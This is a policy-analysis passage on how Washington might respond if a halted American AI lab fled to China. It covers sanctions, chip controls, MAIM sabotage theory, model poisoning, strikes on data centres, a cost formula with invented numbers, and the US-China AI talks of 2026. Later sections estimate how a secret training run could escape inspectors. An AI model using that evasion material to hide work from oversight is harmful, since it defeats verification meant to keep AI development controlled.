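Beijing could waive its rules for the lab, but it would still have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Washington could demand the lab's return, indict its leaders, sanction the Chinese companies and banks that helped it, tighten chip controls, sabotage the project or, at the extreme, attack the data centres where it worked. The milder measures would do the United States little harm, but China has lived with most of them for years, and the most severe could start a war between two nuclear powers.

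### Extradition requests and indictments

Washington could ask China to extradite the lab's leaders even without an extradition treaty. China's Extradition Law of 2000 allows extradition to a country that promises to do the same in return. But the law requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and no published Chinese rule forbids training a frontier model. American prosecutors would do better to charge the leaders with exporting controlled technology without a licence, which China also punishes. Beijing could still refuse, because the law bars extradition for political offences and protects anyone to whom China has granted asylum, as Article 32 of its constitution allows.

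Washington could easily request the lab's return, but China has faced few consequences for ignoring such a request. After Hong Kong let Snowden leave in 2013, the White House said the decision had harmed relations with China, but it imposed no penalty. Washington suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020, so recovering a lab from the city would now be no easier than recovering one from the mainland.

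American prosecutors can also indict people they cannot reach. In 2014 they charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. None has stood trial, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cybersecurity. Charges matter more when the accused travel. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. If indicted, Chinese executives who hired the lab's staff might have to stop visiting Europe.

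The host might retaliate against American allies that make such arrests. Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Washington's request in December 2018. Within days China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for nearly three years, until Meng went home.

### Sanctions on companies and banks

The president could use IEEPA, an emergency law, to freeze the lab's money and also to block dealings with a Chinese company that hosts the lab. The Commerce Department could instead put the company on its Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019. Suppliers would then need a licence to send the company American technology. Huawei survived and now designs the chips that a sheltered lab would probably use, so Washington has little left to deny it. Alibaba would be more vulnerable, because it has many foreign customers and its shares trade in New York.

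Sanctions on banks would do more damage, since the Treasury can cut a foreign bank off from the dollar. It did this to two small Chinese banks, the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over Iran and the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea. China's largest banks each hold trillions of dollars in assets and handle payments for much of the country's trade, so cutting one off would hurt American importers and might cause a financial panic. Beijing could pay the lab through a small bank that did no other foreign business. Washington could sanction that bank with little harm to the American economy, but the sanctions would have almost no effect.

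Tariffs would take longer to impose than before, because the court ruling against tariffs under IEEPA means the president would need another statute. One option, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires an investigation first. American buyers would pay part of the cost. Beijing could also use its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to punish companies in China that helped carry out American sanctions.

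Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discusses such penalties in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks economic pressure is more likely to change a country's behaviour if it extends beyond chips, and that sanctions work best when many countries join. But he is writing about countries that break agreed safety standards. In a one-sided halt, China would not have agreed to any standards, and European governments would have less reason to risk their own trade with China.

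### The chip curbs before the Shenzhen summit

Washington has recently shown that it readily uses chip controls. On 16 November 2026, as President Trump set off for a summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which would stop foreign data centres from serving a lab based in Beijing. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. It had also left an older rule unenforced since early 2025, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The new rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

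The administration was divided over how to regulate foreign chip sales, and officials were preparing for a Chinese response (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Beijing promised "necessary measures" (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

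The summit went ahead anyway. Xi met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had not shown any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for an hour on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Washington had not delayed the rule for the summit, and Beijing evidently did not think the rule justified calling the summit off.

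Each new restriction also leaves Washington with less to threaten later. It could still withdraw permission to sell H200 chips, but Beijing was itself holding up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Cutting off spare parts and repairs for the foreign machines in Chinese chip factories would hurt more, because it would slow production of Huawei's chips. But Washington would need help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines, and the manufacturers would lose some of their best customers.

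### Rare earths

China's best means of retaliating is its control of rare earths, which it used twice in 2025. These 17 metals are used in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes more than 90 percent of the strongest permanent magnets.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145% | Required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them |
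| May–July 2025 | Cut tariffs; restricted sales of chip-design software, then lifted the restriction | Agreed to approve more rare-earth exports |
| September–October 2025 | Extended export controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspended the ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |
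| 2026 | Agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | Agreed to the same extension |

The licences soon affected American factories. In May 2025, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. American officials had long insisted that export controls were not up for negotiation, yet that year they withdrew one control and suspended another while trying to restore rare earth supplies. A president who wanted to punish China for sheltering a lab would have to expect the same pressure, and the Pentagon would be among the buyers facing shortages.

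The pressure remained in November 2026, when Stan noted that a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching. It should weaken as other countries build mines and refineries. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, but the company did not plan to open its large new magnet factory until 2028. Beijing also has other uses for the threat, such as resisting tariffs or American arms sales to Taiwan. Using it to protect a few dozen foreign engineers would give buyers another reason to find new suppliers.

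### The theory that states would sabotage a rival's AI

If sanctions failed, Washington might try to damage the project itself. The best-known theory of such attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the theory and answers its critics.

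The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, holds that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that it dominated every other state, perhaps even neutralising their nuclear weapons. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would also endanger the others. On this view, great powers would threaten to sabotage such a project before either could happen, starting with covert interference in training runs and moving to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Because each side would know that the other could do this, neither would try to win the race outright. The name is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack.

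Hendrycks and Khoja give recursive self-improvement, which they call "intelligence recursion", as an example of what should trigger sabotage. A few dozen engineers waiting for chips in Beijing would be far from that point, though they might reach it if they had brought a model that could already do most AI research. But if a halt had stopped only the American labs, the theory would give Washington a reason to sabotage the leading Chinese labs whether or not any of them had taken in fugitives.

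The United States has sabotaged foreign technology before, reportedly working with Israel to create Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. American law requires the president to sign a written finding before a covert operation and to inform Congress's intelligence committees, but a 2018 law lets the military carry out secret cyber operations without a finding. An operation against China would cost little to carry out, but China might do expensive damage in return. American agencies announced in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the systems of American energy, water and transport providers, and had kept access to some of those systems for at least five years.

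### Whether Washington could see the project

A large data centre is hard to hide because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, it gives off too much heat to put underground easily. They add that most labs have lax security. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers the opposite case, in which China watches an American project. It argues that China would probably have time to respond if progress towards superintelligence took months or years, but that a sudden breakthrough might catch China by surprise.

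Identifying the fugitives' computing would be harder for Washington than finding the building. The fugitives might use 100,000 chips in a data centre that also served an ordinary Chinese company, and satellite images cannot show whose code is running. Brundage observes that knowing exactly where chips are does not reveal what they are doing, and that better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips. The fugitives would mainly contribute such algorithms. If they had taken jobs at several Chinese companies, Washington would have no separate project to attack.

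Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a system of mutual threats can be stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. They include model poisoning among the early steps. If American officials had poisoned the lab's copy of the model before the lab left, they would not need to find that copy later.

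### Whether the threat would be believed, and where it would lead

Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so the state might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still slow a rival, steer it away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defence.

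A threat aimed only at the project would be a poor deterrent, because Beijing would get nothing from the lab if it turned it away. If it took the lab in and Washington wrecked the project six months later, China would have lost some chips but would still have the weights, the written methods and six months of teaching. To deter Beijing, Washington would have to threaten something China already had and valued more.

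In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain the overwhelming lead that the theory assumes is possible. American and Chinese labs are only months apart. If they are right, losing a lab that saved China most of a year would hurt Washington seriously but hardly threaten its survival, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Washington would risk a war over it.

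Sabotage could also escalate. Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack, or respond to a real attack by sabotaging American power stations. It could protect the project by disconnecting its networks and screening its staff, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their theory, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement about a fugitive lab.

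RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the geopolitical race towards AGI as a series of games and works out what each side would most likely do. In the final version, dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI progress. RAND's Michael Mazarr similarly prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. An administration that took this advice would respond to a defection mainly by improving its own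 defences.

### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would put threats of this kind into a treaty. Article XII of their draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, against a state or group when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. They cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter as a legal basis, and argue that the speed of the danger may justify acting first.

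The draft treaty also limits the attacker, which must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, as soon as security allows. It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the treaty's council reviews each action afterwards. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also calls for clearer warnings and escalation steps, but the simplest versions of its scheme need no treaty.

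Most of these safeguards would disappear if China had not signed. It would have made no promise not to retaliate, and it could veto any Security Council resolution against itself. Besides Stuxnet, Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are limited guides to retaliating against China, because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, while the Pentagon estimates that China has about 600 warheads.

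### An armed attack on data centres

Presidents have ordered limited air strikes without asking Congress, under their constitutional powers as commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves the action or extends the deadline. International law is stricter. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack, so Washington would have to rely on the disputed argument that self-defence permits striking first.

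*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses earlier research on preventive war to build a framework for when AI might tempt a state to attack a rival, and applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. A related RAND paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, names the four factors that matter most: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

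Their monopoly scenario most closely resembles a defection. If Washington halted a lab because it had built something no other country had, and the lab then took it to Beijing, American leaders would see a large and sudden shift in power, which would make an attack more tempting. But an attack would work badly, because China could copy the weights to other sites within hours, and it would have worse consequences than almost any other military action Washington could choose. Bombing a data centre would make sense only if the danger lay in the next training run and China had few other places to carry it out.

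In the Perry World House volume, Stanford political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that even a state with advanced AI would have limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed one over interests the target considers vital, because the target could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. His argument applies more to invasion than to sanctions. A foreign lab is probably not a vital interest, and Beijing would not threaten nuclear war to keep its companies off the Entity List. An American missile strike on Chinese territory, however, would threaten China's own security as well as the lab.

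War games are less reassuring. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, usually four teams play leading technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the developers' finding that governments in the game sometimes turn to military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say their concern about this has grown over time. Their findings draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The games can help show how a crisis might develop, but they probably overstate how willing real leaders would be to start a war, because players lose nothing by starting one.

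### Whether the threat would deter Beijing

For the threat to deter Beijing,

*p* × *C* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance that Washington carries it out, *C* is the harm it would add to what China already suffers, and *V* is what China gains by sheltering the lab rather than just hiring some of its staff. If Beijing thought there was one chance in ten of a severe response, the added harm would have to be more than ten times what shelter was worth.

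Washington has already imposed part of *C*. It has blacklisted Huawei, banned sales of the best AI chips and restricted Chinese companies' access to them abroad, and it would probably have done all this without a fugitive lab. Most of what China could still lose comes from the truce. The meetings earlier in 2026 produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions as well as the extension to January, according to Ng. China also sells far more to the United States than it buys. That is a lot to risk for a lab that might save it most of a year. If the truce collapsed, Washington would lose much of its deterrent, because it would already have imposed the tariffs it might have threatened.

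Beijing's estimate of *p* would depend on why Washington had stopped the lab. If a state court had ordered the halt under unfair competition law, or officials had acted in a quarrel with one company, Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington would wreck its trade with China over a business it had closed. The June directive would add to that doubt, since the government went from threatening criminal charges to lifting the controls in 18 days. But a president who had shut down every American lab because a model seemed able to kill millions of people would still fear that model in China. He would already have given up a large part of the American economy to contain the danger, so Beijing would find it easier to believe his threat to accept further economic losses.

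Beijing could also make retaliation less likely by keeping its involvement small and deniable. Washington could hardly sanction a major bank because Tencent had hired nine engineers. A publicly announced institute featuring the lab's founders would be much easier to punish and much harder for an American president to ignore. The threat of retaliation is therefore more likely to change how Beijing takes people in than to stop it from taking anyone.

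## How the answer changes if China has also agreed to halt

Whether Beijing would risk American retaliation to shelter the lab would depend heavily on who else had stopped work. Its reason to take the lab would be strongest if Washington had stopped every American lab while Chinese labs carried on, weaker if Washington had stopped only one company, and weakest if the two governments had agreed to stop together.

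### What each kind of halt does to the prize and the price

If Washington had stopped one lab and left its competitors alone, the lab would have little to offer Beijing, because China could still learn much of the same from the competitors. Most of the lab's engineers would probably join those competitors, so the few who reached Beijing would be those most attached to the project or its founders. Washington would be unlikely to retaliate severely unless it had singled out the lab because its model was unusually dangerous. In that case, Beijing would have more to fear from both the model and the American response.

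If Washington stopped every American lab, a fugitive lab would be worth more to China, which would have no other source of new American models. The lab's lead would shrink every month as Chinese labs kept working, so Beijing would have to decide quickly. Apart from the risk of spies, the lab would add little danger, because other companies in China would already be training similar models. But Washington would be much more likely to retaliate.

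In a joint halt, the lab's lead would last, because nobody else would officially be working. A hidden project could take two years to do what would have taken six months in an open race and still finish first. In theory, that makes sheltering the lab more valuable to China than in a one-sided halt. But the lab would have to work in secret, with fewer chips and colleagues, and Beijing could not boast of having rescued it. If Chinese leaders had agreed to halt because they feared losing control of advanced AI, sheltering the lab would bring that risk back, on their own territory and with a team they did not fully trust.

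If China were caught sheltering a lab, it would face more than sanctions, because American labs would go back to work with far more compute than Chinese labs have. Being that far behind in chips, China gains a good deal from a pause that holds, and it would lose that by cheating. This argument is weaker if Beijing thinks the Americans are already cheating, since it would then expect the halt to collapse whatever it did.

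### A formula for the host

A host could compare these cases with a simple sum:

value of shelter = *pG* + *R* − *qL* − *rC*.

Here *p* is the chance that the lab works productively, *G* is what China gains if it does, and *R* is the propaganda value. The chance of serious retaliation is *q*, and *L* is the harm retaliation would add to what China already suffers. The chance of infiltration or an accident is *r*, and *C* is the harm either would cause.

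Suppose *p* = 0.4, *G* = 10, *R* = 1, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 8, *r* = 0.2 and *C* = 5. The value of shelter is then 4 + 1 − 4 − 1 = 0, so Beijing would have no reason to prefer sheltering the lab to turning it away. These numbers and all the others in the table are invented. The table uses these values for the national halt and varies them for the other cases.

| Halt and response | *p* | *G* | *R* | *q* | *L* | *r* | *C* | Value |
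|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company stopped: shelter the lab | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.4 |
| One company stopped: hire individuals | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| One-sided national halt: shelter the lab | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| One-sided national halt: hire individuals | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Joint halt: shelter the lab in secret | 0.2 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | −9 |
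| Joint halt: hire individuals for permitted work | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |

In the rows for hiring, Chinese companies are assumed to put the recruits into teams that already have chips and managers, so success is likely, but China gains less than it would from a whole lab. Under the joint halt, the recruits do only work the agreement allows, such as safety research. If they secretly trained frontier models, China would be breaking the agreement, just as it would by sheltering the lab.

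Hiring is a better option than shelter in every case, though this follows from the assumption that hiring is much less likely to provoke Washington. In the national halt, *G* would have to rise from 10 to more than 15 for shelter to match hiring, which would require a lab with an unusually large lead.

Small changes can reverse the answer under a national halt. If the lab's lead had halved by the time it got its chips, *G* would be 5 and the value of shelter would fall to −2. If Beijing thought Washington was bluffing and put *q* at 0.25, the value would rise to 2. The answer under a joint halt is less sensitive to such changes. With the other numbers unchanged, Beijing would break even only if it put the chance of serious retaliation at 5 percent.

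The formula simplifies a lot. A saboteur inside the lab would lower *p* as well as raise *r*, so the terms are not really independent. An accident with a very capable model could also hurt people far outside China, and a government that counted only its own losses would set *C* too low. The formula also treats "Beijing" as a single actor, though it is several institutions. A technology company that wanted the engineers would think mostly about *G*, while the Ministry of State Security would get the blame for *C*.

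### Trading the lab back

Beijing might also profit by giving the lab up in a deal with Washington. If *t* is the chance that Washington agrees and *T* is what the deal is worth to Beijing, the formula gains the term *tT*. With *t* = 0.3 and *T* = 5, shelter in the national halt would be worth 1.5 instead of 0. That is still less than the 2.1 from hiring, and *T* would have to exceed 7 for shelter to be worth more. Adding the term is a little crude, because a deal would end the lab's work in China and probably the retaliation too.

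Beijing would probably ask for something better than more H200 chips, since it is already limiting imports of those. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A newer chip, or access to foreign chipmaking machines, would be worth more to Beijing. But Washington would be reluctant to help all of the lab's Chinese competitors in order to get one lab back.

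The lab would also lose value as a bargaining chip over time. Washington would want it back mainly to stop its knowledge from spreading, but after six months in Beijing much of that knowledge would have spread, and China would still have the weights even if it returned the lab. China would therefore do best to trade the lab in the first few weeks, before the lab had done much work for it.

Washington might not have to give Beijing anything. It could lift the halt order, as it lifted the June controls on Anthropic, or offer the engineers pardons and let them decide to go home. Beijing could stop them from leaving, but any other lab thinking of fleeing to China would then see that its own staff might not be allowed to leave.

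A trade is more plausible if a one-sided halt is turning into a joint one. Suppose Washington stopped its labs, one of them fled to Beijing, and the two governments then began to negotiate a shared halt. Beijing could open by offering to close the lab in return for relief from chip controls. The lab's flight might even have helped persuade Washington to negotiate, by showing that labs could escape a one-sided halt. Once both countries had signed, Beijing could hardly demand concessions for returning a lab it had promised not to shelter, though returning it promptly would be good evidence that Beijing meant to keep the agreement.

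### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing are far from such an agreement, but they talked about AI in 2026. They had little to build on, since their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials said they wanted to see whether the two countries should open a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* collects both sides' accounts of the outcome. Bessent told CNBC the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails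 but that they were hard to agree on while the countries were competing. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

Specialists disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from both governments to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and they oppose treating the talks as arms control. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. They also think the industry analyst Paul Triolo expects too much too soon when he suggests that the governments could agree on red lines on issues including model theft and use by non-state actors.

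MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons, without making them conditional on the other's. Parallel halts are possible in principle, but they would leave a gap that a fugitive lab could use. If China had stopped its own labs without promising anything to Washington, sheltering an American one would contradict its policy but break no agreement. In the formula, the danger would be as high as in a joint halt, but the loss from retaliation might be closer to that in a national halt. Changing *L* from 20 to 8 in the joint-halt row raises the value of shelter from −9 to −3.

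By September, China and the US had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping AI safety separate from bargaining over chips. If the same officials handle AI and tariffs, they could more easily bargain over a lab as part of a wider deal.

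Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi still urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). The White House then announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

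Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

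Bessent described the agenda for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

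### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both of them thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what that meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the official Chinese account does not support its headline's claim of an agreement. That account, from the state news agency Xinhua, appears in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and does not mention guardrails. According to Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation in areas including "super intelligence".

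The general sentiment is better supported than the phrase. Trump told Fox News the same day that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report summarised in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Yet he had just told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. These positions are compatible if he would accept a few rules agreed with Xi but none written by an international body. They leave very little room for a halt, which would be the strictest form of control.

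Bessent reported the most specific result on his return, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne. He also said American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this is unlikely to propose that both sides halt.

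The arrangements the American and Chinese governments announced in 2026 do not include a halt, and nothing obliges either government to return a lab. If an American lab fled to Beijing under these arrangements, China could let it work without breaking any agreement on AI. But China would have something to lose, because a quarrel over the lab could sour the next meeting between Trump and Xi, which was due in Miami in mid-December with the tariff truce still unsettled.

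### Whether the lab would count as a non-state actor

The closest thing to a relevant commitment is the protocol that Bessent described in May. Washington could argue that it covers a lab that defies its government, since a private company is a non-state actor. That argument would be hard to win, because Bessent spoke of stopping such actors from getting hold of the models, which suggests thieves, criminals or terrorists, while a lab already has the model it built. The Wire China reports that the May agenda was expected to cover non-state actors misusing open-source tools, which is also a different problem.

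China could shelter the lab and then claim that it was no longer a non-state actor. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, which it defines as people or bodies "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Under that definition, a lab that fled would be a non-state actor only until China authorized its work. The resolution does not cover AI models, but Chinese diplomats could borrow its definition.

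A red line on model theft, as Triolo suggests, would fit some cases better. It would clearly apply to an employee who copied the weights and flew to Beijing. But if the lab's board had approved the move, Beijing could reply that nobody had stolen anything.

Washington could still use the incident channel to tell Beijing that a lab had left with a dangerous model and what the model could do. Beijing could not then claim ignorance if something went wrong. The warning might lead Beijing to handle the model more carefully, but it would also confirm that the model was worth having.

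A real joint halt would need a clause about fugitives, and hostile states have agreed to one before. In 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, agreed that each would either return or prosecute people who hijacked planes and boats to its territory. Both wanted to stop the hijackings. China might see a similar advantage in a fugitive clause, since it already restricts travel by its own AI experts and would not want them to continue forbidden work in California. But such agreements can end because of other disputes, as when Cuba cancelled the 1973 agreement after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner in 1976.

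A joint halt would also remove one obstacle to extradition. China would have to ban frontier training to enforce the halt, so the lab's work could become a crime in both countries. Chinese law would still forbid handing over Chinese citizens, which would protect some of the lab's Chinese-born staff. The agreement would therefore have to let Beijing prosecute them.

### Whether Beijing could hide a lab during a joint halt

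China could sign a joint halt and then cheat. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1975. It secretly employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Hidden programmes can also have deadly accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

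A fugitive American lab would be an odd choice for a secret project. If Beijing wanted to cheat, it could use Chinese engineers whom its security services already trusted and nobody abroad was looking for. American investigators would have a list of everyone who had worked at the lab, and would notice if forty of them disappeared. The monitoring and inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would make the project even harder to hide, and any of the forty could earn a pardon by reporting it. The lab's weights would be much easier to hide than its staff, so a cheating government would do best to send the Americans home and give the weights to a Chinese team.

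The project would also need chips that inspectors did not know about. A frontier training run would take 10,000 H200s nearly ten months. Suppose inspectors and spies had a 10 percent chance of finding the project in any month. Over ten months, their chance of finding it would be

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent.

A cluster of 100,000 Huawei chips could finish the main run in one to four months, which would cut the chance of detection to between 10 and 34 percent at the same monthly rate. But that many missing chips would be easier to notice, and the calculation leaves out the months of experiments before the main run. The monthly rate of 10 percent is a guess, and it could be far too high if the agreement relied on each side to declare its own chips. Washington does not know exactly how many chips Huawei has made, so Beijing could leave some out of its declaration from the start.

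If the halt bound only the United States and China, China might prefer to place the lab in Russia. Russia could give the lab asylum while Chinese companies quietly supplied the chips, and China could deny that it was sheltering anyone. But the chips would have to cross a border that American intelligence watches closely, and Russia would control both the lab and whatever it built. China would be risking the halt to give Russia a more capable model than Chinese labs were allowed to train.
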